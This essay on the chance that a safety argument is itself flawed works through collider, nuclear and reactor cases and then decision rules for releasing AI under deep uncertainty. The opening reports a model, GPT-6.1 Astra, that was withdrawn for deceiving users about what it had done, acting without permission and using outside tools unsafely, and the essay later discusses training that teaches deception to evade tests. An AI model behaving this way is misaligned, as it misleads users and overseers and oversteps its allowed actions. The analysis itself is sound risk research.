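In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, began reaching customers. The newsletter thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to Jain, the new model did worse than the old one on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

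Both models come from the same company and generation, so this is about as favourable a case for inheritance as possible. Anyone who assumed that 6.1 would behave at least as well as 6 would still have been wrong. One case isn't enough to estimate how often new versions get worse, but it makes 90% confidence in the next version harder to defend. This result is also compatible with approximate continuity, because a model's abilities can grow smoothly while its honesty declines.

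The tests themselves did carry over. OpenAI compared the two models on the same qualities and found the decline before any customer used the new version. With the long-running model, the old tests had missed the problem, and staff discovered it only by using the model. A developer can thus reuse its tests on a successor as long as the successor fails in ways the tests were designed to detect, but it has to run them again on each new model.

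Nobody can test a model that has not been trained, but OpenAI has since set out what it wants to be able to show before training begins. The company hopes to put the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra through further reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. Those models would share most of their training with one that failed, and the further training could either remove the deception or teach the model to hide it from the same tests.

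## The chance that the safety argument is itself mistaken

Anyone who wants assurance about an AI system before it exists has to rely on an argument. Suppose someone argues carefully that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. That figure is right only if the argument contains no serious mistake, and competent people make serious mistakes in far more than one in a billion arguments.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out what the chance of a mistaken safety argument implies for estimates of very small risks. Its main example is particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth, but the reasoning applies to any argument that concludes a risk is tiny.

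### The formula

Let X mean "the disaster happens" and A mean "the argument is sound". (In a safety guarantee, A stood only for the listed assumptions. Here it also includes the correctness of the reasoning.) Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The experts' calculation supplies only P(X | A), the chance of disaster given that their argument is sound. Suppose this is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a 1% chance of happening if it is flawed:

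P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵

The risk is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure of one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the second term, the chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens. If the disaster did happen, a flaw in the argument would therefore be by far the most likely explanation.

With the same two guesses about flaws, other calculated risks change as follows:

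| Calculated risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 100,000 |

Allowing for the chance that the safety argument is mistaken hardly changes the estimate of an ordinary risk, but it limits how low the estimate of a very small risk can go. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Nobody reasons reliably enough to justify treating a risk of 10⁻⁴⁰ differently from one of 10⁻⁹.

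The correction also matters only when the stakes are high. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire can be ignored, but the same chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

Ord and colleagues used retractions as evidence of how often arguments are flawed. In a large database of medical research, journals had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000, mostly because of honest errors. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 100 and 1,000 in every 100,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, since many never lead to a retraction, but it may be lower in physics than in medicine.

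### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory is the general science behind it, the model applies that science to the case, and the calculation works out the answer. The chance that all three are good enough is:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation)

If the theory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculation each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, the argument as a whole has about a 1 in 500 chance of being flawed.

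| Part | In a forecast of an asteroid's path | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Newton's laws of motion and gravity | Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the rock |
| Model | The asteroid's position and speed, and which planets to include | The designers of a 1954 hydrogen bomb left out an important nuclear reaction |
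| Calculation | Working out the path | NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program supplied imperial units and another expected metric ones |

A theory can be false and still be adequate. Newton's laws are good enough for most asteroids but not for electrons.

Mistakes in calculation are common even when lives depend on the answer. Hospital staff give the wrong drug dose about 1–2% of the time. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful, and suggest that they make a mistake in about 1 in 1,000 simple calculations. Calculations done by computer can also be wrong because of software bugs. A standard search routine in Java had a bug that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists.

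Formal verification can almost eliminate calculation errors, but a correct calculation doesn't help if the model it relies on is wrong. Replacing an informal argument with a checked proof therefore removes only part, often the smaller part, of P(not A), the probability that the argument is mistaken.

### Whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air

During the Second World War, physicists in the American atomic bomb project considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and if this heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction would spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton's view that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of humanity.

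The physicists concluded that the air wouldn't burn, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument in a secret report in August 1946, more than a year after the test.

Their argument compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which fast-moving electrons turn energy into radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three assumed that every collision at high energy causes a reaction. Even so, the losses were larger at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains.

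A factor of 1.6 is a small margin when the future of life on Earth depends on it, but the report also contained a second argument. To start a spreading reaction, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to such a temperature. A rough calculation from the report's figures suggests this would require the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, compared with about one kilogram in the Nagasaki bomb. Radiation escaping from a larger ball of hot air would also collide with electrons and carry off even more energy.

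The physicists knew a lot about the relevant structure, including what air is made of, how strongly nuclei repel each other and how electrons radiate at high temperatures. They replaced the main unknown, the reaction rate, with a pessimistic limit. The two lines of defence were also partly independent, because a mistake about nitrogen wouldn't make the bombs any bigger. But the same people produced both, and they ended by asking for further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

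Several countries have since exploded more than 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, the largest with the energy of about 50 million tons of TNT. Since the laws of physics don't change between tests, this is very good evidence that explosions up to that size don't ignite the air. It is weaker evidence about whether the reasoning in 1945 was sound. Suppose that before the first test, someone thought "there is no danger" and "there is a 10% chance that this test ends the world" were equally likely to be right. After surviving the test, that person should still give the second view a probability of 47%.

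In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory repeated the analysis with more advanced methods and concluded that no explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. The oceans would need about 20 times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite them. This work is better evidence for the 1946 conclusion than the world's survival of nuclear explosions, because it explains why the conclusion was right.

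### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the bomb's designers predicted a yield of five to six megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which splits into helium and tritium when it absorbs a neutron. Tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, fuses easily with deuterium and releases a lot of energy. The designers treated the rest, lithium-7, as if it would hardly contribute. But The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* explains that neutrons from the explosion turned lithium-7 into tritium and helium too, and the extra tritium fueled more fusion.

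Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the theory of nuclear reactions was correct but the designers left one reaction out. The designers made this mistake even though they knew which isotopes their device contained, worked in one of the most exact sciences, and had every reason to be careful.

The safety planning was better than the usual story suggests in one way and worse in another. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report in *Castle Bravo*, a history based on government records, that the yield was "not a total surprise". The scientists running the test had asked the designers to also calculate the largest yield they thought possible, and the actual yield of 15 megatons was within that limit. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, used an even higher limit of his own to set the safe distances for people and aircraft. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have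 prevented deaths in the explosion itself.

The planners had no such margin for the fallout. Radioactive debris landed on three inhabited atolls and exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation. It also covered a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield, because a mushroom cloud's size doesn't depend strongly on the bomb's yield. A seven-megaton test at Bikini eight weeks later produced a cloud about as tall and wide.

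The planners misjudged the fallout because of an earlier test. In 1952, a hydrogen bomb called Mike yielded 10.4 megatons but left surprisingly little fallout nearby, apparently because most of the debris stayed high in the atmosphere. The authorities had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship for that test. For the 1954 series, they decided to avoid evacuations if possible, partly to save money. Much of Bravo's debris then came down within hours.

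The planners therefore had an independent safeguard against a mistake about the yield, but none against a mistake about the fallout. They had predicted how one explosion would behave from the record of another, as AI developers do when they judge a new model by an earlier model's record. They had also given up the precaution that would have worked even if the prediction was wrong.

A single test can refute an argument by failing but can't confirm it by succeeding. The Bravo test refuted two arguments, but we can't infer from it how often arguments of this quality fail, especially since people remember failures better than tests that went as planned.

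### Colliders and the end of the Earth

In 2000, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven began smashing atomic nuclei together. Some people feared that it might produce strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. If strangelets exist, are stable and have a negative charge, one might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them until the whole Earth had become strange matter.

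Brookhaven asked a group of physicists, including Robert Jaffe, to review the danger. They gave theoretical reasons to doubt that dangerous strangelets exist, and also made the cosmic ray argument. Fast particles from space have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can provide. The Moon has survived, so such collisions seem to be safe.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't require a correct theory of strange matter. But when a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon, whatever it produces flies off at high speed and may pass through without reacting. Head-on collisions between two beams can leave slow debris, which has more time to react. Another group, led by Arnon Dar, therefore looked at collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Any strangelets from these would slow down, end up in new stars and make the stars explode. The group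 used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate a risk of less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it was supposed to limit.

The physicist Adrian Kent made a different criticism in 2004. He pointed out mistakes in how the reports had stated their probabilities, and he objected to treating the resulting bounds as reassuring. A bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year allows a risk of up to 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years. With six billion people on Earth, that is up to 120 expected deaths, not counting future generations. His second objection would apply even if the safety argument were perfect, because someone still has to decide how small a risk is acceptable.

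In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that the Earth's survival shows collisions are safe. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, anyone left to study the question would live on one of the few planets that had survived, and would see a long record of safety. The Earth's survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

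The original argument was unsound, but Tegmark and Bostrom repaired it using the Earth's age and reached the same conclusion. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to happen. The Earth formed fairly late, so disasters must be rare. They put the risk from colliders at less than 10⁻¹² per year.

### Three arguments about black holes

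Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up near Geneva in 2008, the main worry was that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Steven Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments against this in 2008, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

1. Several physical theories imply that so small a black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. Suppose it doesn't evaporate. Cosmic rays would then have made such black holes too, and any with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. Only neutral ones could still be a danger, but a black hole that can get rid of its charge would probably also evaporate.
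3. Suppose it is both stable and neutral. In some theories it would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first. In the others, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, much faster than astronomers observe.

Ord and colleagues praise this structure. Like redundant components, though, the arguments add safety only to the extent that their flaws are independent, and they share some physics. If a common theory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in a way that ruins all three, the chance that they fail together is at least 1 in 10,000, however many more arguments physicists add that rely on the same theory.

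Ord and colleagues still didn't think the case was complete. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the total probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. They thought such a low figure needed a separate argument, which the safety report didn't provide.

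The LHC has been colliding particles for more than 15 years without destroying the Earth, but this is almost no evidence that 10⁻⁴⁰ was a sensible estimate of the risk. If the true risk had been one in a million per year, we would still have had a 99.998% chance of surviving that long.

### The reactor study

Parts of a nuclear power station, at least the smaller ones, fail often enough for engineers to collect data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) used such data in 1975 to estimate the risk from American reactors. The commission describes it as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment.

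The method follows an accident from its start. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. If nothing else can save the core, this sequence melts it about once in 100,000 years. Analysts list all the sequences they can think of and add up their probabilities. For the reactors in the study, the total came to about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

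Critics attacked both the list and the numbers. The physicist Henry Kendall argued in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) that the study probably underestimated both the chance of an accident and the damage. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, criticises the study for assuming, among other things, that builders follow every design exactly, parts don't wear out with age and the reactor vessel never fails.

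The commission then asked the physicist Harold Lewis to chair an independent review, published as *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). According to the commission's summary, the group concluded that the study had "greatly understated" the error bounds on its accident probabilities, that the study's executive summary described its contents poorly, and that the study's authors had ignored or evaded some good criticisms.

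In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said his group was sure only that the study had overstated the precision of its risk estimate. They had no reason to think the estimate was too high or too low.

Others thought the central estimate was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* found it most likely that the study's average risk was 12 times too high and that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. The Electric Power Research Institute, which electricity companies fund, accepted that the error bars might be too narrow but disputed the word "greatly", according to *WASH-1400* (1981), which compares the predictions with operating experience. The two sides disagreed about the direction of the error but mostly agreed that the uncertainty was larger than the study had stated.

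In March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The study had named small leaks and human error as important causes of core melts, and this accident involved both. American reactors have now run for nearly 5,000 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt by now would be about 22%, so a single melt doesn't contradict the estimate.

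The worldwide record is less favourable. At the study's rate, we would expect one meltdown in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, but five reactors have melted down in three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. At that rate, the probability of five or more independent meltdowns would be about 0.4%, but the three at Fukushima weren't independent because one tsunami caused them all. The probability of three or more separate accidents would be about 8%. The Chernobyl reactor also had a very different design from those in the study.

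The analysts knew their reactors in detail, down to individual valves, but they had few independent ways to check their overall estimate. The accident record now provides one, and it suggests that the estimate was roughly right or too low, perhaps by a factor of a few. It is much less useful for checking the study's figures for the very worst accidents, which are too rare for any record to test.

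### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of a flaw

One objection to the formula is that it replaces one number with two that are much harder to know. Nobody has a list of 10,000 similar arguments about colliders from which to count the flawed ones. Ord and colleagues accept this and say we have very little idea what value to give P(X | not A), but they reply that crude guesses are enough. It makes no practical difference whether an argument has a 1 in 500 or a 1 in 5,000 chance of being flawed, because both are vastly larger than one in a billion.

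This reply works for P(not A), but P(X | not A) can vary much more. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as with RHIC, where correcting the flaw led to an even lower estimate. The disaster also has to be possible, and for strangelets that requires several unlikely things to all be true. A physicist could reasonably put P(X | not A) at one in a billion for strangelets, which would make the correction negligible. The formula is most useful for showing how much the result depends on P(X | not A), but people still have to estimate that probability themselves.

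A flaw in a safety argument could mean that the true risk is higher or lower than the calculated one. If the calculated risk is 10⁻⁹, the true risk can be lower by at most 10⁻⁹, but it could be higher by far more. Doubts about the argument should therefore raise our estimate of the risk. For the same reason, doubts about an argument that disaster is nearly certain should make us less worried.

### Whether the method discredits every assurance

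Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for flaws in any safety argument doesn't rule out everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. No one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But nobody knows of a way it could, so they consider the world just as likely to end if we held on to the pencil, and the two tiny risks cancel out.

I find this convincing for pencils, but it doesn't settle which disasters to take seriously. An imaginative person can describe a mechanism for almost any disaster. Physicists proposed strangelets as a serious hypothesis, but a sceptic might still ask why that makes a strangelet disaster more likely than one nobody has described.

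The formula can also be applied to itself, and even strong doubts about the method leave a large correction in place. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and we should believe the experts' figure of 10⁻⁹, and a 10% chance that we should believe the corrected figure of 10⁻⁶ from Ord and colleagues' own example. The average is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, which is still 100 times the experts' figure.

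Under this method, some assurances still deserve more trust than others, because P(not A), the chance that the argument is unsound, is much smaller for some than for others. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people independently redo the calculation, that researchers look for separate theories and models that lead to the same conclusion, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively. They also suggest testing the same model on smaller, more common accidents, as engineers can with reactors. They think such steps could often reduce the chance of error by several powers of ten.

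### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

Independent arguments help only if the people making them haven't all missed the same possibility. In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford described a deep version of this difficulty, the "problem of unconceived alternatives". Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out all the rivals they can think of. Stanford argued from the history of science, especially nineteenth-century theories of heredity, that they have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted.

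If Kelvin had asked ten colleagues to check his estimate of the Earth's age, they might all have approved it, because none of them knew about radioactivity. A red team can likewise miss a flaw that depends on something none of its members know. Engineers call a reason that would break the argument in a safety case a defeater, and they can answer only the defeaters that someone has thought of.

One could resist Stanford's conclusion because science now has far more people looking for alternative theories, and physicists have tested their theories very thoroughly at everyday energies. Past failures in the study of heredity may be weak evidence about the chance of a surprise in physics at those energies. Stanford could answer that Kelvin's contemporaries also thought their physics was nearly complete.

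A better defence is to use arguments that don't depend on a list of possibilities, such as the cosmic ray argument. If billions of natural collisions have already occurred that are similar enough to the artificial ones, the argument holds whether or not anyone has thought of the right theory. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction shows that even this condition must be checked carefully.

An AI system of unknown design has no natural record against which to check a safety argument. Suppose a developer argues that a future model won't be able to deceive its overseers because it will lack each of the four known ways to do so. If three teams confirmed this, a mistake in the checking would be very unlikely. But their agreement would do little to lower the chance that there is a fifth way, which may depend on design features no one has invented yet.

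## Choosing without agreed probabilities

If a safety argument may be flawed, the overall risk depends mostly on how likely a disaster is when the argument fails. No one can defend a particular figure for that probability for AI systems that nobody has designed. Developers and governments still have to decide whether to build and release these systems. Decision theorists have proposed several ways to choose without a probability of harm, but these methods can lead to different choices from the same facts.

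In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight explained when a probability is defensible. A champagne producer loses nearly the same share of bottles to bursting every year, so it can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone who invests in a new kind of business has no similar cases to count. The investor may feel 70% confident, but nobody can check that figure.

Some decision theorists reply that people always have probabilities, because we can discover them by offering bets. Daniel Ellsberg described a problem for this view in 1961. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, as if black's probability were below one third. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if black's probability were above one third. No single probability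 fits both choices. One can call this pattern a mistake or a reasonable response to not knowing the proportion.

### One choice and three rules

Suppose a developer can release a new AI system to everyone now, release it in stages to larger and larger groups, or halt the project. The future may be benign, mixed or harmful. The payoffs in this table are purely illustrative, and other numbers could change every result below:

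| | Benign | Mixed | Harmful | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 6 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Staged release | 7 | 5 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the developer knows that the three futures have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, it can compare expected values. Releasing now is worth 0.90 × 10 + 0.09 × 6 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.04. Staged release is worth 6.70 and halting 0, so the developer releases now.

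Maximin requires no probabilities. The developer compares the worst payoff of each option and chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest. That option is halting, whose payoff can't fall below 0.

Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities either. The regret of an option in a given future is the best payoff available in that future minus the option's own payoff. If the future is benign, halting has a regret of 10 because the developer could have had a payoff of 10 by releasing now. The developer chooses the option whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest, which here is staged release. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, though the two lead to the same choice only in special cases.

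The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* why there is no agreement on which of these rules is best. They quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson's remark that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting". Almost everyone accepts that one should reject a dominated option, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. None of the three options in the table is dominated, though, so this principle doesn't settle the choice. There are reasonable ways to choose among them, but no best way.

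### How much precision the choice requires

The developer may not need an exact probability. Suppose only the benign and harmful futures are possible, and p is the probability of harm. The expected values are:

release now: 10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p

staged release: 7(1 − p) − 5p = 7 − 12p

Releasing now and staged release are equally good when the risk, p, is 3/48, or 6.25%. Releasing now is better below that figure, staged release is best between it and 58%, and halting is best above 58%. Two experts who estimate the risk at 0.1% and 5% should therefore make the same choice, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 50. Experts who estimate it at 5% and 8% should choose differently because their estimates fall on either side of 6.25%.

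The payoffs matter as much as the probabilities, so agreeing on the probabilities would not end the dispute. If harm after an immediate release means a loss of 500 instead of 50, the break-even point falls from 6.25% to 0.6%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) illustrates this with a model that uses stated probabilities of human extinction. A planner with low risk aversion accepts a fairly large chance of extinction in return for faster economic growth, while a more risk-averse planner accepts almost none.

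### How the rules can go wrong

Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes. If staged release led to a loss of only 0.01 in the harmful future, a developer using maximin would still halt, giving up a possible gain of 7 to avoid that loss.

The choice also depends on which futures we list. Suppose we add one in which a careless rival takes over the market if the developer halts, with payoffs of 2 for releasing now, 1 for staged release and −60 for halting. With this future included, halting has the lowest worst-case payoff, and maximin favours staged release.

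Minimax regret has a different weakness, because adding an option that nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the developer could also spend its money on emergency defences, with payoffs of −15, −5 and 12 in the original three futures. The best payoff in the harmful future is now 12, so the largest regret rises to 17 for staged release and 12 for halting. Emergency defences have a regret of 25 if the future is benign. Under minimax regret, the developer should therefore switch from staged release to halting, even though the only change is an extra option that it rejects.

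All these rules require a complete list of futures. Dominitz and Manski describe decision theory as a theory of "known unknowns", since the decision maker has to specify the possible states of the world in advance. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI doesn't meet this condition, because nobody can conceive of all the relevant events. A developer can add a future called "something else", but would have no payoffs to enter for it.

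### A set of probabilities in place of one

Imprecise probabilities are a compromise between a single figure and none. The planner works with a set of probability functions, such as all those that some competent expert defends. If the experts' estimates of p range from 1% to 20%, the expected values for the benign and harmful futures are:

| | If p is 1% | If p is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 9.4 | −2 |
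| Staged release | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |

Staged release beats halting at every probability in the set, so the planner can drop halting without settling the experts' dispute. Which of the remaining two options is better depends on which probability is right. The planner can treat both as acceptable, or compare their lowest expected values and choose staged release (4.6 against −2).

Comparing the lowest expected values gives the same choice as ordinary expected value if the set contains only one probability function, and the same choice as maximin if it contains all of them. This rule also fits the bets in Ellsberg's example. The chance of drawing black could be anywhere from zero to two thirds, so a cautious person prefers red, whose chance is known to be one third.

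Deciding which estimates belong in the set is difficult. If the planner excludes every risk estimate above 5%, releasing now is better under all the remaining estimates. People who could not agree on a probability may also disagree about the set's limits.

A planner who always prepares for the worst member of the set may also fail to learn. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent on two gambling machines whose chances of paying out can change at every step, perhaps because an adversary changes them. The agent secures an average reward of at least 0.4 from one machine and avoids the other, which might pay only 0.3, even if the other repeatedly pays more. This is right if an adversary can change the odds at any moment, but too cautious if past results help predict future ones. The paper also includes an environment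 in which the agent does learn.

### Robust decision making

Real policies involve far more than three futures. In RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), published by the American policy research institute, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes describe a method for such cases called robust decision making. They look for a strategy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. The method has five steps:

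1. List the available actions, the uncertainties that nobody involved controls, the ways in which actions might lead to outcomes, and the standards by which different people would judge those outcomes.
2. Use a computer to run each strategy through a large number of futures, from hundreds to millions. Each future combines one set of assumptions about how the world works with one set of values for the uncertain quantities.
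3. Find out what the futures in which a strategy fails have in common.
4. Revise the strategy to deal with those conditions, and run it again.
5. Ask people to invent surprises that break with current trends, and test the strategy against these too.

For example, suppose an AI developer plans to give more people access every 30 days unless it notices damage. The computer simulates futures in which damage becomes visible between 1 and 100 days after the first misuse. The plan fails whenever the delay exceeds 30 days, because more people get access before anyone notices the damage. The developer could wait 100 days between stages instead. If the longer wait fails in futures where a rival releases a similar system within 60 days, the developer might keep the 30-day stages but pay auditors to search for misuse. It would then test how good the auditors would have to be.

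The RAND team applied the method to economic growth and the environment. They tested and rejected a series of strategies, then settled on one that sets ten-year environmental goals and adjusts policy every year to meet them, within limits on cost. It did well in most of the futures they tried, according to four different sets of values. They then described the few futures in which it would fail, so that decision makers could see the risks of adopting it.

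Someone therefore still has to judge, at the end, whether the remaining dangerous futures are likely enough to justify further protection, though nobody has to forecast the whole century. The share of computer runs that fail doesn't measure that likelihood, since a 3% failure rate may only mean that the analysts included few bad futures. More runs also won't reveal a danger that is missing from all the models, which is a serious limitation for AI systems of unknown design.

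### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer, developed a method called info-gap theory for what he calls severe uncertainty, and published a book on it in 2001. The planner starts from a best estimate and chooses a minimum acceptable result, then asks how wrong the estimate could be before each option falls below that minimum:

robustness of an option = the largest h for which its result stays acceptable whenever the true value is within h of the estimate

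Suppose the developer's best estimate of p is 1%, and it wants an expected value of at least 4. Releasing now meets this requirement until p reaches 10%, so the estimate can be 9 percentage points too low. Staged release meets it until p reaches 25%, a margin of 24 points, so it is more robust. If the developer instead demands at least 6.5, the margins shrink to about 4.8 points for releasing now and 3.2 for staged release, and releasing now becomes more robust. Info-gap theory thus shows how much safety margin a developer loses by setting a more ambitious goal.

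Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, objects that info-gap theory searches only around the starting estimate, although it is meant for situations where that estimate may be badly wrong. Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100, and the best guess is 20. Plan A works from 10 to 30 and fails everywhere else. Plan B works everywhere except between 26 and 27. Plan A tolerates an error of 10 and plan B an error of only 6, so the theory favours plan A, even though it fails across 80% of the range. Sniedovich also argues that the theory is a version of maximin limited to values near the estimate.

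Sniedovich's objection doesn't always matter. In the release example, more harm is worse for both active options, so any starting estimate at which both are acceptable leads to the same ranking. Defenders can also reply that a best estimate usually contains some information, so it makes sense to look near it first. This is a fair reply for a bridge or a water supply, where engineers have records. But for an AI system that nobody has designed, the estimate may be little better than a guess, and in that case the objection is very strong.

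### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting for more information is often a poor plan, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to change while it is new, but people don't yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol is an example of entrenchment. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s. By the 1970s, when researchers had good evidence that even low levels of lead harm children, refineries and car engines had depended on it for decades. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. But entrenchment doesn't make change impossible. In 1987, governments agreed to cut the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, though manufacturers had used them in refrigerators and spray cans for about half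 a century.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily correct once they discover a mistake. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall one whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly advises regulators to be ready to act early and to revise the rules quickly as conditions change.

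A small trial can sometimes provide information before a technology becomes entrenched. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses this for companies that adopt AI. Suppose a system is equally likely to bring a company a gain of 1 or a loss of 1. Deploying it immediately is worth 0 on average, but if the company can learn the outcome before deciding, it gets 0.5 on average. If the possible gain and loss are both 10, immediate deployment is still worth 0, but learning the outcome first is worth 5. Greater uncertainty therefore strengthens both the case for a trial and the case against committing. This holds only if the damage a trial can do is limited, which it wouldn't be for an AI system that could copy itself out of the trial.

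### For and against precaution

Under the precautionary principle, people shouldn't wait for proof of serious harm before acting to prevent it. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under a stronger version, whoever introduces a technology must first show that it is safe.

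One argument for precaution is that a wrong decision to wait is usually easier to undo than a wrong decision to go ahead. Suppose halting for a year costs the developer one unit and reveals for certain whether the future is benign or harmful. The developer then releases the system if it is safe, for a payoff of 9, and otherwise gets 0. Waiting has an expected value of 9(1 − p), which is higher than releasing now once p exceeds about 2%, and higher than staged release at any p. Without the option to wait and learn, the break-even risk was 6.25%.

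The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a version limited to catastrophes, which he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to AI and concludes that the principle would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. Sunstein adds that governments should choose the cheapest effective measures.

Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, which is the best-known objection to it. Halting AI could delay new medicines or leave the field to a less careful country, and nobody can prove that it won't. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

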